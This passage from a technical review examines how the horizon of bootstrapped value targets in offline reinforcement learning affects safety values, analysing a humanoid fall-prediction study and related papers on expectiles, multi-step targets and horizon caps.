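The strongest evidence for long targets comes from sums of rewards. The puzzle in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* on which one-step errors built up is a combination lock with a fixed sequence of states and two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward, the wrong one sends it back to the start, and every step costs one point until the agent reaches the goal. (The "horizon" in the title is the number of bootstrapped updates between a state and the goal, so reducing it means lengthening the bootstrap horizon.)

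In a lock with 4,096 states, information about the goal passes through about 4,096 estimates with one-step targets but only 64 with 64-step targets. The experiment used data for which both methods have the same correct values, so old actions introduced no bias. Both methods fitted their training targets about equally well, but the 64-step values were much more accurate and led to better performance on long locks.

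The same study also used four simulated robot tasks, each with up to one billion recorded steps. Scripts generated the data by moving through mazes, pressing buttons or picking up cubes at random. Four standard methods, two of which use one-step targets, often stopped improving well below full success. Even a network with 591 million parameters, up to 35 times the usual size, did not solve the hardest task, which involves eight cubes. Lengthening the value targets alone substantially improved performance on many of the tasks, although no method mastered all four. The data contained another policy's actions, which biases longer targets, but the reduction in accumulated error evidently outweighed the bias in those cases. According to the paper, such targets implicitly assume near-optimal behaviour within short stretches of the recordings.

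Errors also accumulate in safety values in states that lead to a violation, where the maximum passes on both overestimates and underestimates. In other states, a maximum can stop an error, unlike a sum. For example, once a car has passed its closest point to an obstacle, small errors in later estimates don't affect the values of earlier states.

### Why long horizons have hurt

Ghanem and Ghogho derive the cost of old actions for sums of rewards when the aim is to learn the best possible policy. They assume an n-step target with the correct value at its end. The error in that target is

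noise − Σ γᵏΔₖ, summed over k = 1 to n − 1.

Here Δₖ is the future reward lost by taking the old action at step k instead of the best available one. The noise comes from chance events and averages to zero, but it makes individual targets vary. The sum, called behavioural drift, can only grow with n. If each Δₖ is 0.1 and γ is close to 1, then on average a 16-step target is about 1.5 too low, while a one-step target is correct.

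The drift is milder for safety values. The best policy is the one that keeps the worst signal as low as possible, so in a deterministic system an old action can raise the target but never lower it. The drift still can't shrink as n grows, but it is at most the sum of the individual gaps and often much less. If a driver brakes late at five junctions, only the closest call determines the maximum, whereas a sum would include all five. When the values are for a particular controller that isn't optimal, the drift can go in either direction, as the car example shows.

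To reduce the drift, Ghanem and Ghogho train the model on an upper expectile of the n-step targets instead of their average. An expectile at level τ is a weighted average in which targets above the estimate get weight τ and targets below it get weight 1 − τ. It equals the ordinary mean at τ = 0.5 and approaches the maximum as τ approaches 1. They reason that a low return often reflects a poor later action, which the new policy need not repeat.

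Horizons of 4, 8 and 16 steps were tested on two tasks, with two ways of deriving a policy from the learned values. Three of the four combinations of task and method did best at 8 steps, and none did best at 16. Across 20 other tasks in four groups, ordinary multi-step targets raised the average success rate from 18.2% to 28.5%, but two of the groups had lower success rates. Four-step targets with an expectile level of 0.8 raised the average to 69.0%.

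An upper expectile also gives extra weight to lucky outcomes. By their bound, it can exceed the mean target by up to (2τ − 1)/(2(1 − τ)) standard deviations, which is 1.5 at τ = 0.8 and 49 at τ = 0.99. In a test with strong random disturbances, the method succeeded in 59.0% of attempts at τ = 0.8, compared with 48.4% for ordinary multi-step targets. The best result, 89.3%, came from combining τ = 0.95 with a penalty for disagreement among the value networks.

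*Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (Kang and Kwon, 2026) also examines variation in the recorded outcomes. Its comparisons include the existing algorithms FQL and BFN with one-step and multi-step targets. The table shows success rates in percent for four of the paper's task groups.

| Task and data | FQL, one-step | FQL, multi-step | BFN, one-step | BFN, multi-step |
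|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a large maze, consistent data | 79 | 91 | 71 | 81 |
| The same maze, exploratory data | 20 | 1 | 22 | 17 |
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 1 | 3 | 0 | 74 |
| Handling household objects | 57 | 18 | 85 | 57 |

In the exploratory data, the same action leads to success in some recordings and failure in others. Kang and Kwon attribute FQL's collapse to this variation. But multi-step targets also did badly on the household objects, a task they don't class as noisy, so variance may not be the whole explanation. Drift from poor recorded actions could produce the same result.

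Their own method keeps multi-step targets but learns the full distribution of returns and ranks actions by an average that gives more weight to low returns. In the continuous version of this rule, at its usual setting, an action that always returns 0.5 scores 0.5, while one with an even chance of returning 0 or 1 scores 0.125. The method's success rate reached 95% on the consistent maze data and 84% on the exploratory data, though very long horizons still reduced it.

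This remedy pushes estimates in the opposite direction from the upper expectile, which gives more weight to the best outcomes. Whether to favour good or bad outcomes depends on why they differ, which logs seldom record. If one driver braked and another didn't, the good outcome is the relevant one, because a better policy can choose to brake. But if one car hit a patch of ice, no choice at that moment would have removed it, and ignoring the bad outcome would hide a real danger.

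The variance argument partly applies to maxima. These tasks reward little except reaching a goal, so their returns resemble a safety signal that records only whether a violation occurs. Two recordings of the same action can then give opposite targets. But unlike a sum of many rewards, a maximum can't vary by more than the range of a single signal.

### When cutting off the future reverses the ranking

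Nidadala and Guthi (2026) raise a more fundamental objection in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In their example task, an agent repeatedly chooses between a greedy action that earns one point and a patient action that earns nothing. Even one greedy choice triggers a large penalty at the end. With ten decisions and a penalty of 100, always being greedy earns 10 points before the penalty and −90 overall, while always being patient earns 0. An algorithm that counts only the rewards from the ten decisions therefore ranks the worse policy higher, however much data it has.

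The same reversal is possible with a maximum. Suppose one controller swerves around an obstacle, which briefly raises the signal to −0.2, and is safe afterwards. Another drives straight, with the signal at −0.8, and crashes just after the recorded window ends. Within the window, the controller that crashes looks safer. The gap can't grow without limit as it can with summed rewards, but a wrong sign is enough to make an alarm fail.

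The construction does not apply directly to bootstrapped targets. Nidadala and Guthi count n-step returns among the methods that reduce the horizon, but their proof drops everything after the window without adding an estimate of it. A correct estimate at the end of the window would bring the penalty or the crash into the target and restore the right order, provided the state shows whether the agent has made a greedy choice. Otherwise, two situations with different outcomes would look the same. The result is therefore a warning about Monte Carlo targets from recordings that end too early and bootstrapped targets with poor final estimates. It doesn't contradict the combination-lock experiment, in which longer targets add recorded data and still bootstrap at the end.

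### Expectiles for safety values

Two studies of safety values use expectiles to avoid estimating values for unseen actions. Both learn from maxima (or minima, with the sign reversed) and use one-step targets. Because a low signal is good here, the expectile has to favour low values.

Suppose that in some state, a log records braking, with a value of −5, as often as not braking, with a value of +5. The ordinary average is 0. An expectile that gives the lower values a weight of 0.8 is −3, and weights of 0.9 and 0.99 give −4 and −4.9. As the weight rises, the estimate approaches −5, the value of the best recorded action, and the network never has to evaluate an action outside the log.

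*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied this to real driving data. Its safety signal combines the overlap between the car and an obstacle with a measure of the car's stability, since a swerve that avoids a collision can still cause a skid. Five professional drivers made more than 300 emergency manoeuvres. Adding mirrored and shifted copies of the recordings brought the data to about 4.4 million time steps. About 35% of the trajectories ended in a collision.

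They trained two networks. One learns the action value Q(x, u) from the discounted one-step target with γ = 0.99. The other learns a state value V(x) from the action values of recorded actions, using an expectile with a weight of 0.8 on the lower ones. The target for Q uses V at the next state, so training never requires a value for an action that the drivers didn't take. In principle, this design also separates the effect of the drivers' choices from chance, because the Q network averages over the different outcomes of the same action and the expectile applies only to differences between actions. But exactly the same state and action rarely occur twice, so the separation depends on how well the Q network generalizes.

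Jiang and colleagues then used V as a cost when training a steering policy in simulation. This policy returned the car to its lane in all ten runs, compared with seven of ten when the cost was the present safety signal. Neither version collided. On a slippery test track at about 15 m/s, the car's peak sideways speed was 0.67 m/s with the policy trained on V and 1.24 m/s with a conventional planner and controller. These results show that V was useful for training, but they don't measure how often it misjudges a state.

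The other study, *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025), learns a safety filter from recordings. It uses one network and applies the expectile directly to the one-step targets. This too avoids unseen actions, because each target uses only the recorded next state. But the expectile favours lucky outcomes as well as good actions, because no separate action value averages out chance.

In Tayal and colleagues' simulated vehicle task, which had no random disturbances, 96.5% of episodes were safe at an expectile level of 0.5, which reflects the average recorded behaviour. The rate rose steadily to 98.3% at 0.99, about halving the number of unsafe episodes. The highest level did worse on public data from simulated walking robots, which are less predictable. For a one-legged hopping robot with a speed limit, the average violation cost was zero at levels up to 0.9 but 0.27 at 0.99, and the reward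 fell from 770 to 527. The pattern was the same for two other robots, with smaller increases in violation cost. Tayal and colleagues chose 0.9 for their main experiments.

They also tested the effect of training on unseen actions. For the vehicle, they learned a safety value through a trained model of its dynamics, which can introduce actions outside the log. With this method, 94.6% of episodes were safe, compared with 98.3% for their usual method, although errors in the dynamics model may account for part of the difference. Their finished filter still uses a learned dynamics model to choose its corrections when it runs, so it can take actions that the log doesn't contain.

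Neither study tried longer targets, so the only evidence on whether they help or hurt when learning from another policy's data comes from work on sums of rewards. In theory, longer targets can be combined with an expectile. Neither a maximum nor an expectile enlarges the largest gap between two candidate functions, so an n-step version of the discounted target would still be a contraction. But a longer target includes more chance events, and an expectile that favours low signals would underweight more of the unlucky ones.

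Expectiles also change which policy the value describes, because they make it approximate the safest behaviour that the log supports rather than the behaviour of a particular controller. If a log contains both early and late braking, the value at 60 m moves towards −5. That suits a safety filter whose backup controller brakes early, but an alarm for the late-braking controller would not sound before the crash. The most direct solution for that alarm is to record the late-braking controller itself, in a simulator or on a closed track.

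## What the humanoid experiment shows

The claim that long horizons are less robust comes from a test on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid. Chen and colleagues pushed the robot and measured how early each safety value predicted its falls. They trained every value in a simulator with exact safety signals, so the experiment tests how noise and distribution shift affect the values at deployment, not how noisy training data affects them. The CMU Intelligent Control Lab's *Humanoid Robots* page lists the study as a paper for the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning.

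### Tasks, baselines and scores

The study has three simulated tasks. In the first, the robot walks on flat ground after a random disturbance at the start of each episode. The second replaces the flat ground with slopes and stairs and adds 187 terrain height measurements to the inputs. In the third, a 50-gram ball flies at the robot's torso every 3 to 5 seconds, from 2 to 5 metres away and at 3 to 6 m/s. The safety signal for the ball task is the largest of three terms: the balance signal, a distance term that rises from −1 to 0 as the ball gets close, and a contact term that is +1 for a hit and −1 otherwise, so a near miss never counts as a violation.

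Chen and colleagues compared λ = 0.99, 0.95, 0.5 and 0 with two baselines. The first is the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues. The second is a supervised network trained to predict the largest signal in the rest of each recording, which is the Monte Carlo target. They call the second a "miracle baseline" because, outside a controlled task, it is hard to divide a robot's operation into episodes that show the whole outcome.

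Besides the miss rate, Chen and colleagues report two scores. Temporal recall is the warning time as a share of the longest warning possible. In the recorded fall from the earlier examples, the robot passes 45 degrees 0.8 s after the first reading, so an alarm at the third reading, 0.4 s before that point, has a recall of 50%. Value error is the mean squared difference between the learned value and the largest signal in the rest of the recording. All three measures depend on the assumption that a robot that is safe at the end of an episode would have stayed safe, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this can bias the labels.

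### Short horizons ran out of training time

The table gives the simulation results, with recall and misses in percent.

| Method | Flat: recall | Flat: misses | Flat: value error | Rough: recall | Rough: misses | Ball: recall | Ball: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.99 | 99.98 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 97.92 | 6.49 | 99.40 | 6.12 |
| λ = 0.95 | 99.97 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 96.43 | 9.23 | 98.63 | 9.15 |
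| λ = 0.5 | 56.52 | 31.91 | 0.71 | 52.40 | 45.45 | 44.80 | 48.02 |
| λ = 0 | 26.39 | 47.42 | 1.00 | 21.97 | 60.17 | 23.85 | 59.63 |
| Discounted | 22.05 | 49.31 | 1.04 | 21.94 | 59.68 | 22.61 | 60.47 |
| Supervised | 99.99 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 99.35 | 2.71 | 99.72 | 2.05 |

The two long horizons nearly match the supervised baseline's recall, while λ = 0.5 gives about half the possible warning and λ = 0 about a quarter. Chen and colleagues conclude that one-step targets cannot reliably pass on information about distant violations.

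That conclusion is too strong, because asymptotic bias can't explain the gap between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0. Their fixed points are almost identical, with alarms starting 69 and 68 steps before a severe violation. If both models had finished training, their scores would have been nearly equal.

The results match the earlier estimate that an alarm could spread about 10 states during training with λ = 0 and 20 with λ = 0.5. Measured recall also roughly doubles between the two settings, rising by a factor of 2.1 on flat ground, 2.4 on rough ground and 1.9 in the ball task. On flat ground, recall is 26% with λ = 0 and 57% with λ = 0.5, so the two estimates imply similar times between the disturbance and the violation, 38 and 35 steps. This is only a rough check, since falls differ in length and recall is an average of ratios. But if a typical fall takes fewer than 40 steps, a one-step value with a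 reach of 68 steps would raise the alarm almost as soon as the disturbance occurred.

Training was short for a bootstrapped method. Each of the 2,000 updates used 256 states, so a model trained on 512,000 targets drawn from about two million recorded states, or about one target for every four states. The supervised baseline can learn from so few targets, but a one-step model has to train on the same kinds of fall many times.

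The discounted baseline is further evidence that longer training can improve recall. For the physical robot, Chen and colleagues trained it for 10,000 updates with the same loss. Its recall in the balance task rose from 22% in simulation to 62% on the real recordings, although the real recordings should be harder. The walking policy and the inputs also changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to training length alone. In the ball task, the same baseline's recall fell from 23% to 14%, so longer training doesn't explain all of the results.

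These results are a good reason for a team with a fixed training budget to choose a long horizon. They do not show how the horizons would compare if each had enough training.

### Results on the physical robot

For the physical tests, Chen and colleagues trained a new walking policy for a G1 with 29 joints instead of the 37 in simulation. During training, they varied the floor friction and the robot's mass and pushed it every five seconds, so that the policy would work on the real robot. They then recorded this policy in simulation and trained new safety values on the recordings.

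On the real robot, the researchers ran a balance task on flat ground, in which they pushed the robot, and a collision task, in which they threw balls at it. Motion-capture cameras around the room tracked the robot and the ball. The robot has no sensor for contact with the ball, so a ball within 0.3 m of the robot counted as a hit.

| Method | Balance: recall | Balance: misses | Balance: value error | Ball: recall | Ball: misses | Ball: value error |
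|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.99 | 80.91 ± 4.96 | 20.31 | 0.19 | 73.59 ± 9.20 | 30.54 | 0.48 |
| λ = 0.95 | 82.24 ± 10.15 | 20.31 | 0.21 | 72.09 ± 9.13 | 31.83 | 0.47 |
| λ = 0.5 | 84.26 ± 11.78 | 18.77 | 0.24 | 48.78 ± 27.09 | 48.35 | 0.58 |
| λ = 0 | 74.25 ± 22.35 | 31.80 | 0.26 | 41.29 ± 23.66 | 53.99 | 0.66 |
| Discounted | 62.07 ± 19.42 | 45.21 | 0.44 | 13.52 ± 6.97 | 72.20 | 0.75 |
| Supervised | 84.42 ± 13.26 | 19.92 | 0.27 | 79.63 ± 9.67 | 23.21 | 0.48 |

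In the balance task, λ = 0.5 has a higher recall than λ = 0.99 and a slightly lower miss rate, but a larger value error. For a fall that takes one second, the difference in recall amounts to 0.03 s of extra warning, or less than two control steps. In the ball task, λ = 0.99 is clearly better on all three scores.

On the balance task, the one-step model (λ = 0) does worse than λ = 0.5 on every score, so the results are not evidence that shorter horizons are better in themselves. If relying on the near future were what made a value robust, the one-step model should have benefited most.

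### Noisy bodies and smooth balls

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tasks to how predictable the future is, which matters more for long horizons than for short ones. The balance value depends entirely on the robot's own noisy sensors. The ball task has the same noise, but its value depends mostly on the ball, which follows a smooth path that the cameras track well.

The ranking in the ball task doesn't need this explanation, because long horizons also performed best in simulation, where the readings were exact. A ball there is in the air for 0.3 to 1.7 s (17 to 83 control steps), so a value with a horizon of only a few steps will leave out most of its flight.

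Smooth tracking also doesn't seem to have prevented long horizons from performing worse on the real robot. Compared with simulation, recall at λ = 0.99 was 26 points lower in the ball task and 19 points lower in the balance task, and the miss rate was 24 and 20 points higher, respectively. If noisy body sensors were the main problem, performance should have dropped more in the balance task.

A serious weakness of this comparison, and of the whole experiment, is that the values in the simulation results differ from those Chen and colleagues tested on the robot. The simulation values come from a different policy, used different inputs and had a fifth of the training. Measuring robustness requires scores for the same value on clean and on real data, but the published results contain no scores on clean data for the values used on the robot. Before the transfer, λ = 0.5 may have been as accurate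 as λ = 0.99, or it may have been less accurate and then lost less.

The supervised baseline is the best available check on the claim that long targets are fragile on a noisy robot. It learns from whole recordings, so if the claim were true, it should have done worst in the balance task. Instead, it has the highest recall, at 84.42%, and a miss rate between those of λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.99. Its value error of 0.27 is higher than any λ model's, which could be a sign of fragile margins. But λ = 0.99, which has the longest targets among the λ models, has the lowest value error, so value error doesn't consistently rise with target length either.

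A study of another robot gives weak support for training on outcomes. In *Standing Tall*, Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai (2025) trained a model to predict the time left before a fall, using labelled recordings of Digit, a two-legged robot 1.6 m tall, being pushed while it stood still. The model's average estimate at the alarm was 1.14 s in simulation and 1.04 s in 13 runs on the real robot, which suggests that a look-ahead of about a second can carry over from simulation to hardware. However, a recovery controller took over after every alarm, so these runs don't show whether or when the robot would have fallen.

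### How large the difference is

The balance result could also be due to chance. Chen and colleagues list a single random seed, so each row of the table describes one trained network. The spread after the ± sign must then come from differences between recordings, and it doesn't measure how much the scores would change if they retrained the model with a different seed.

The result is uncertain even as a comparison between these particular networks. The recalls at λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.99 differ by 3.35 points, less than the standard deviation of either. If we treat the two sets of scores as independent, a difference of this size would need about 59 recorded falls to reach two standard errors, while the 24.81-point difference in the ball task would need six. Chen and colleagues don't report how many pushes or throws they recorded. Comparing the networks fall by fall could be more precise, because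 both were evaluated on the same recordings, but it would require the individual scores.

Recall also varies less from fall to fall with λ = 0.99. One standard deviation below the mean, it is 76%, compared with 72% for λ = 0.5. From the same data, a designer who worries about the worst falls could reasonably prefer the longer horizon.

### Extra loss terms

In simulation, the λ models learned only from their targets. For the physical robot, Chen and colleagues added three terms to the λ models' training loss: a lower-bound penalty, a monotonicity penalty and a loss on the sign of the value. The discounted baseline had none of these terms, so its poor scores on the robot can't be attributed to its targets alone.

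These terms could also obscure the differences between λ settings. The paper doesn't specify which labels the sign loss used. They may have been the labels that the data set stores for every state, which record whether the rest of the recording stays free of violations. If so, every λ model learned the sign from complete outcomes, and λ mainly affected the size of the value. λ = 0.5 could then have a good recall and miss rate, which depend only on the sign, but a larger value error, as it does in the balance task. If the labels instead came from the sign of each training target, the loss added no information about the more distant future.

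The monotonicity penalty could have a similar effect. Along a trajectory, the true safety value can never rise, because the worst signal still to come can only stay the same or drop. Penalizing estimates that rise would push danger back to earlier states without waiting for the target network and without the loss from δ. This could give short horizons some of the look-ahead that their targets lack.

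Comparing λ = 0 with the discounted baseline suggests that the extra terms mattered. In simulation, their recall differed by less than 5 points in every task. On the robot, where λ = 0 had the extra terms and the discounted baseline didn't, recall was higher with λ = 0 by 12 points in the balance task and 28 in the ball task. But in the ball task, λ = 0 and λ = 0.5 both had much lower recall than the supervised baseline, so the extra terms can't have fully replaced a long horizon.

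### No score for false alarms

A network that predicted a violation in every state would have a recall of 100% and a miss rate of zero. Of the three scores, only value error would penalize it, and in the balance task λ = 0.5 has a worse value error than λ = 0.99. The higher recall at λ = 0.5 might therefore reflect a general tendency to give higher values, including in states where the robot is safe.

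Noise can even improve recall, because the score uses the first moment the value reaches zero, whether or not it stays there. Suppose noise pushes a value above zero in 2% of readings, independently of the robot's state. The chance of at least one such reading in a given second is 64%, and an early one would count as a long warning. The robot's sensors also can't detect a person's push until it lands. If timing starts before the push, no value can reach 100% recall without a false alarm.

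Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, show why false alarms need to be counted as well as misses. Their monitor, from the same laboratory, predicts whether a G1 could make an emergency stop without falling or hitting something. They labelled each state by simulating the complete stop, so their training involves no bootstrapping. With states from simulated runs, the final monitor missed 12% of unsafe states and raised false alarms in 6% of safe ones. They trained another monitor on states recorded from the real robot and tested it on five new recordings, again simulating the stops. It missed 6% of unsafe states, half the first monitor's rate, but raised false alarms in 30% of safe ones.

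Small shifts in a value's level can produce differences like those between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.99. When Sun and colleagues lowered the alarm threshold of a simulated monitor from 0.55 to 0.53, misses fell from 10.9% to 6.0% and false alarms rose from 3.2% to 6.4%. In the balance task, the miss rates of λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.99 differ by only 1.5 percentage points, so a comparison at a single threshold can't establish which value better separates safe from unsafe states.

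### An experiment that could settle it

It would help to test whether the trade-off exists before developing the principled way of handling it that Chen and colleagues call for. Most of that testing could be done in their simulator.

Every model should train to convergence on the same recordings, with the same loss. With one-step targets at the published settings, an alarm moves back one state every 200 updates, so reaching the full 68 states would take about 14,000 updates. That is seven times as many as in the simulation experiments, and it would take more if the network fits slowly. Comparing λ = 0 with λ = 0.5 is a convenient test of convergence, because training isn't finished until their values nearly agree. The comparison should also include the supervised baseline. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) treats training on outcomes and training by backups as complementary,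 and its robot commits to an emergency stop only when an estimator of each kind predicts success.

Sensor noise and changes in dynamics then need separate tests. The researchers could test noise alone by adding errors to the inputs of finished recordings. The robot's motion stays the same, so the correct values also stay the same. They could test dynamics alone by making new recordings with a changed robot or floor and giving the models exact readings.

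In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) give suitable magnitudes for sensor noise and errors in the dynamics. They identified six causes of falls in experiments with a physical G1 and reproduced them in simulation. They made sensor noise 2 to 10 times stronger than in the controller's training. For errors in the dynamics, they varied joint stiffness and damping between 0.2 and 3 times their normal values and moved the centre of mass by 10 cm. They combined up to three causes in each run to produce realistic falls, so the effects of individual causes can't be separated in their data.

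Sun and colleagues varied one factor at a time. Changes in joint damping and motor gains barely affected their monitor, but higher friction raised its miss rate from 11% to 25%. With more grip, a sudden stop tipped the robot over the edge of its feet, a kind of fall missing from the training data.

The possible explanations lead to different results when there are several seeds per model and the alarm thresholds give every model the same false-alarm rate on clean data.

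| Explanation of the balance result | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Sensor noise harms long targets | λ = 0.99 falls behind λ = 0.5 as input noise grows, with the dynamics unchanged |
| A long effective look-ahead is fragile, however the model learned it | One-step targets with δ = 0.999 lose at least as much accuracy as λ = 0.99 |
| The extra loss terms helped short horizons | The lead of λ = 0.5 disappears without them |
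| Chance | The order of the models changes from seed to seed |

Another test would need the physical robot but no new training. Motion capture can measure the tilt and rotation of the robot's body during a push more accurately than its onboard sensors. The researchers could evaluate the same safety values twice on each recording, once with the onboard readings and once with the motion capture data. If the motion capture data restores the accuracy of λ = 0.99, sensor noise caused the loss. If it doesn't, the more likely cause is a difference between how the real and simulated robots move.

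## How practitioners set the horizon and correct the value

Until someone runs those tests, a team that trains a safety value has to choose a horizon on incomplete evidence. One rule of thumb is to match the horizon to how long failures take, and another is to match it to how long hidden conditions last. Some methods combine several horizons instead. Other corrections, such as training with noise or recalibrating the alarm threshold, do not change the horizon.

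### Matching the horizon to the time to failure

Chen and colleagues recommend, in a single sentence, that the mean horizon 1/(1−λ) should reflect the usual time to failure. They did not test the rule, but it is easy to apply. For failures T seconds ahead, at 50 steps per second, it gives

λ = 1 − 1/(50T).

Failures 0.4 s ahead are 20 steps away, so λ should be 0.95. Failures 2 s ahead are 100 steps away, so λ should be 0.99.

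At both of these settings the mean horizon equals the time to failure, but only a little over a third of the targets include the violation, because short draws are the most common in a geometric distribution. The rest depend on the model's estimate.

The fixed-point formula for a single hazard shows when this rule is enough. With δ = 0.99, a severe fall 0.4 s ahead eventually raises an alarm at any λ, even with one-step targets, so the rule mainly speeds up training. The choice of λ matters more for a mild violation with a worst signal of +0.2. One-step targets then give 18 steps of warning, just short of the 20 needed, while λ = 0.95 gives 34. When the hazard is 2 s ahead, λ = 0.99 gives enough warning of the severe fall but only 72 of the 100 steps needed for the mild violation. The mild violation requires λ = 0.995, which makes the mean horizon twice as long as the rule suggests.

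The cap also limits the mean horizon. With the published cap of 200 steps, λ = 0.99 gives a mean of 69 steps, or 1.4 s, so a team that wants a mean of 2 s has to raise both the cap and λ.

Falls on the same robot also differ in length, and it is better to set λ for the slow ones, because λ = 0.99 still draws a horizon of 20 steps or fewer 18% of the time, whereas λ = 0.95 draws one longer than 100 steps only 0.6% of the time.

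The balance test on the physical robot gives the rule little support. Among the λ models, λ = 0.5 has the highest recall, but its mean horizon is 0.04 s, far shorter than any fall. Its lead in recall may well be due to chance.

### When hidden conditions last longer than the fall

Gözel's analysis of a hidden push suggests setting the horizon by the push's correlation time rather than by the time to failure. The harm from hidden state had dropped by half once the mean horizon was 1.9 to 3.4 times the correlation time. For a correlation time of 20 steps, that is a horizon of 38 to 68 steps, or λ between 0.974 and 0.985. For the same robot, the time-to-failure rule gives λ = 0.95 if falls take 0.4 s.

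When the rule based on time to failure and the rule based on hidden state give different horizons, the longer one is usually the better starting point. A horizon too short for the time to failure mostly slows training, which more updates can make up for, but one too short for the hidden state changes the fixed point, which more training cannot correct.

This advice fails when the hidden condition lasts for the whole recording, as a worn ankle joint or a slippery floor does. Gözel's rule would then require Monte Carlo targets, which would still only give the average value across worn and healthy ankles. It works better to measure the condition or give the network memory so that it can infer the condition. The advice also fails when the recordings come from an older controller, because a longer horizon includes more of that controller's decisions in each target.

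In the opposite case, failures develop slowly but hidden conditions pass quickly. The designer can then keep λ moderate and raise δ, since the two have the same effect on how far back an alarm reaches. With λ = 0.95 and δ = 0.995, the alarm for a severe violation reaches back 158 steps, nearly as far as the 166 steps at λ = δ = 0.99. But this slows training, because the contraction factor rises from 0.50 to 0.91 and removing a wrong starting guess then takes about seven times as many rounds.

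### Mixing short and long targets

λ-Reachability already mixes horizons, but λ fixes the proportions. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, set the proportions directly, with half of the targets one-step and half multi-step. They learn the value under the best control and the worst disturbance within given limits, for a fixed period ahead. With the sign convention used here, the targets are

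- One-step: y = max( ℓ(x₀), V(x₁) )
- Multi-step: y = max( ℓ(x₀), …, ℓ(x_M), V(x_M) )

For the one-step target, the algorithm tries the upper and lower limits of each control and disturbance and compares the values of the resulting states. For the multi-step target, two learned policies choose the control and the disturbance for M steps, with M drawn from a geometrically decaying distribution. The one-step target keeps the value close to that of optimal behaviour, and the multi-step target keeps it consistent with what the learned policies do.

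Mixing one-step and multi-step targets produced only a tiny measured gain. For a simulated car that had to reach a target among obstacles, Feng and colleagues compared the success rates of the learned policy and a numerical solution over 20,000 test states. The gap was 0.21 percentage points with an even mixture, 0.22 with multi-step targets alone and 0.34 with one-step targets alone. Each figure had a spread of 0.06 to 0.09 points, so the mixture and the multi-step targets are indistinguishable. The two kinds of target also differ in how actions are chosen, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon.

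Other parts of the method mattered far more. In a task where two cars pass each other on a narrow road, the full method succeeded 99.7% of the time. It divides the 8 s ahead into windows, trains a separate network for each and works backwards from the last. Success fell to 9.3% with one network for the whole period, and to 65.6% without a fine-tuning stage at the end of each window. Fine-tuning simulates the policies from a state to the end of its window, takes the worst signal on the way and adds the finished value at the boundary. This gives a long target with a reliable estimate at its end, and is better evidence for long horizons than the mixture. But fine-tuning requires a simulator that can start from any state.

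Suppose λ-Reachability uses the same mixture, where half of the targets are one-step and the other half use λ = 0.99, with δ = 0.99 and no cap. The alarm for a severe violation then reaches back 164 steps, compared with 166 without the one-step half. The difference is small because one-step targets move back only one step at a time, so the target that spans the violation is nearly always a long one.

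The mixture does much more harm when part of the state is hidden. For the robot whose hard push is visible only at the moment of impact, half of the targets take their value from the next reading, where a hard push looks like a gentle one. This lowers the value of the hard push from +0.89 to +0.34. Adding one-step targets therefore does little harm only if the observations contain the information needed to predict the outcome.

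### Capping the horizon

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (Chung, Lee and Oh, 2026) limits the longest horizons instead. Its universal horizon model is a network that takes a state, an action and a number n, and generates a plausible state n steps later under the policy being evaluated. It learns by matching its n-step prediction to its own (n−1)-step prediction from the next recorded state. A value target then needs only one generated state, rather than a chain of n states each generated from the last. The model can be inaccurate for actions missing from the data, so in the main experiments its training uses the recorded next action, rather than the policy's own choice, 30% of the time. The targets therefore still partly reflect the decisions recorded in the data.

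The algorithm samples the horizon from a geometric distribution and sets any draw above a cap to the cap (winsorizing). In the main experiments, this affects roughly the longest fifth of the draws.

Chung and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated tasks with mazes, cubes and puzzles. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Value targets | 50 standard tasks | 25 tasks with poor data | 25 long tasks |
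|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 35 | 23 | 5 |
| Geometric horizon, recorded trajectories | 52 | 23 | 13 |
| Geometric horizon, learned model, no cap | 48 | 38 | 16 |
| Capped horizon, learned model | 55 | 39 | 22 |

Across all 100 tasks, the capped model succeeded about 43% of the time and the uncapped one about 38%. When Chung and colleagues varied only the cap, capping a tenth or a fifth of the draws worked better on some of the long tasks than leaving them almost uncapped. The best cap depended on the task. Performance on a task with four cubes was good only when a fifth of the draws were capped, while results on one of the puzzles were more stable with a tenth.

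These values are sums of rewards, and the learned model's advantage over recorded trajectories arises largely because other policies produced those trajectories. A team with recordings of the controller it wants to monitor doesn't have that problem. Recorded trajectories can also do better than a learned model. In the largest humanoid maze, they gave a success rate of 46%, compared with 10% for the capped model.

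The winsorized cap is useful even without the model. If λ-Reachability shortened draws above 200 steps to 200 instead of discarding them, the mean draw at λ = 0.99 would be 87 steps rather than 69. For any hazard less than 200 steps away, the fixed point would be the same as with no cap, because a 200-step draw would still include the violation. The alarm would reach back 166 steps instead of 138. Chen and colleagues discard long draws because these would otherwise pile up on the final state of a recording. That happens only near the end of the recording, so a team could keep their rule for the last 200 steps and winsorize everywhere else.

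Chung and colleagues also raise the mean horizon gradually during training, because their model's long predictions are poor at first. In one giant maze, the method learned nothing useful without this schedule. This reason doesn't apply to recorded signals, which are accurate from the beginning. With recorded signals, the unreliable part of an early target is the bootstrapped estimate, and using a high λ from the start limits its influence.

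### Requiring two estimators to agree

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* combines the two extremes of the horizon when the robot must choose between a controlled stop and a damped fall after someone presses the emergency stop. One network, trained on the outcomes of complete stops, estimates the probability that the controlled stop will succeed. Another, trained with Hamilton-Jacobi backups on the robot's physical state, estimates whether the robot can still reach a safe stop. The robot attempts the controlled stop only if both networks predict success.

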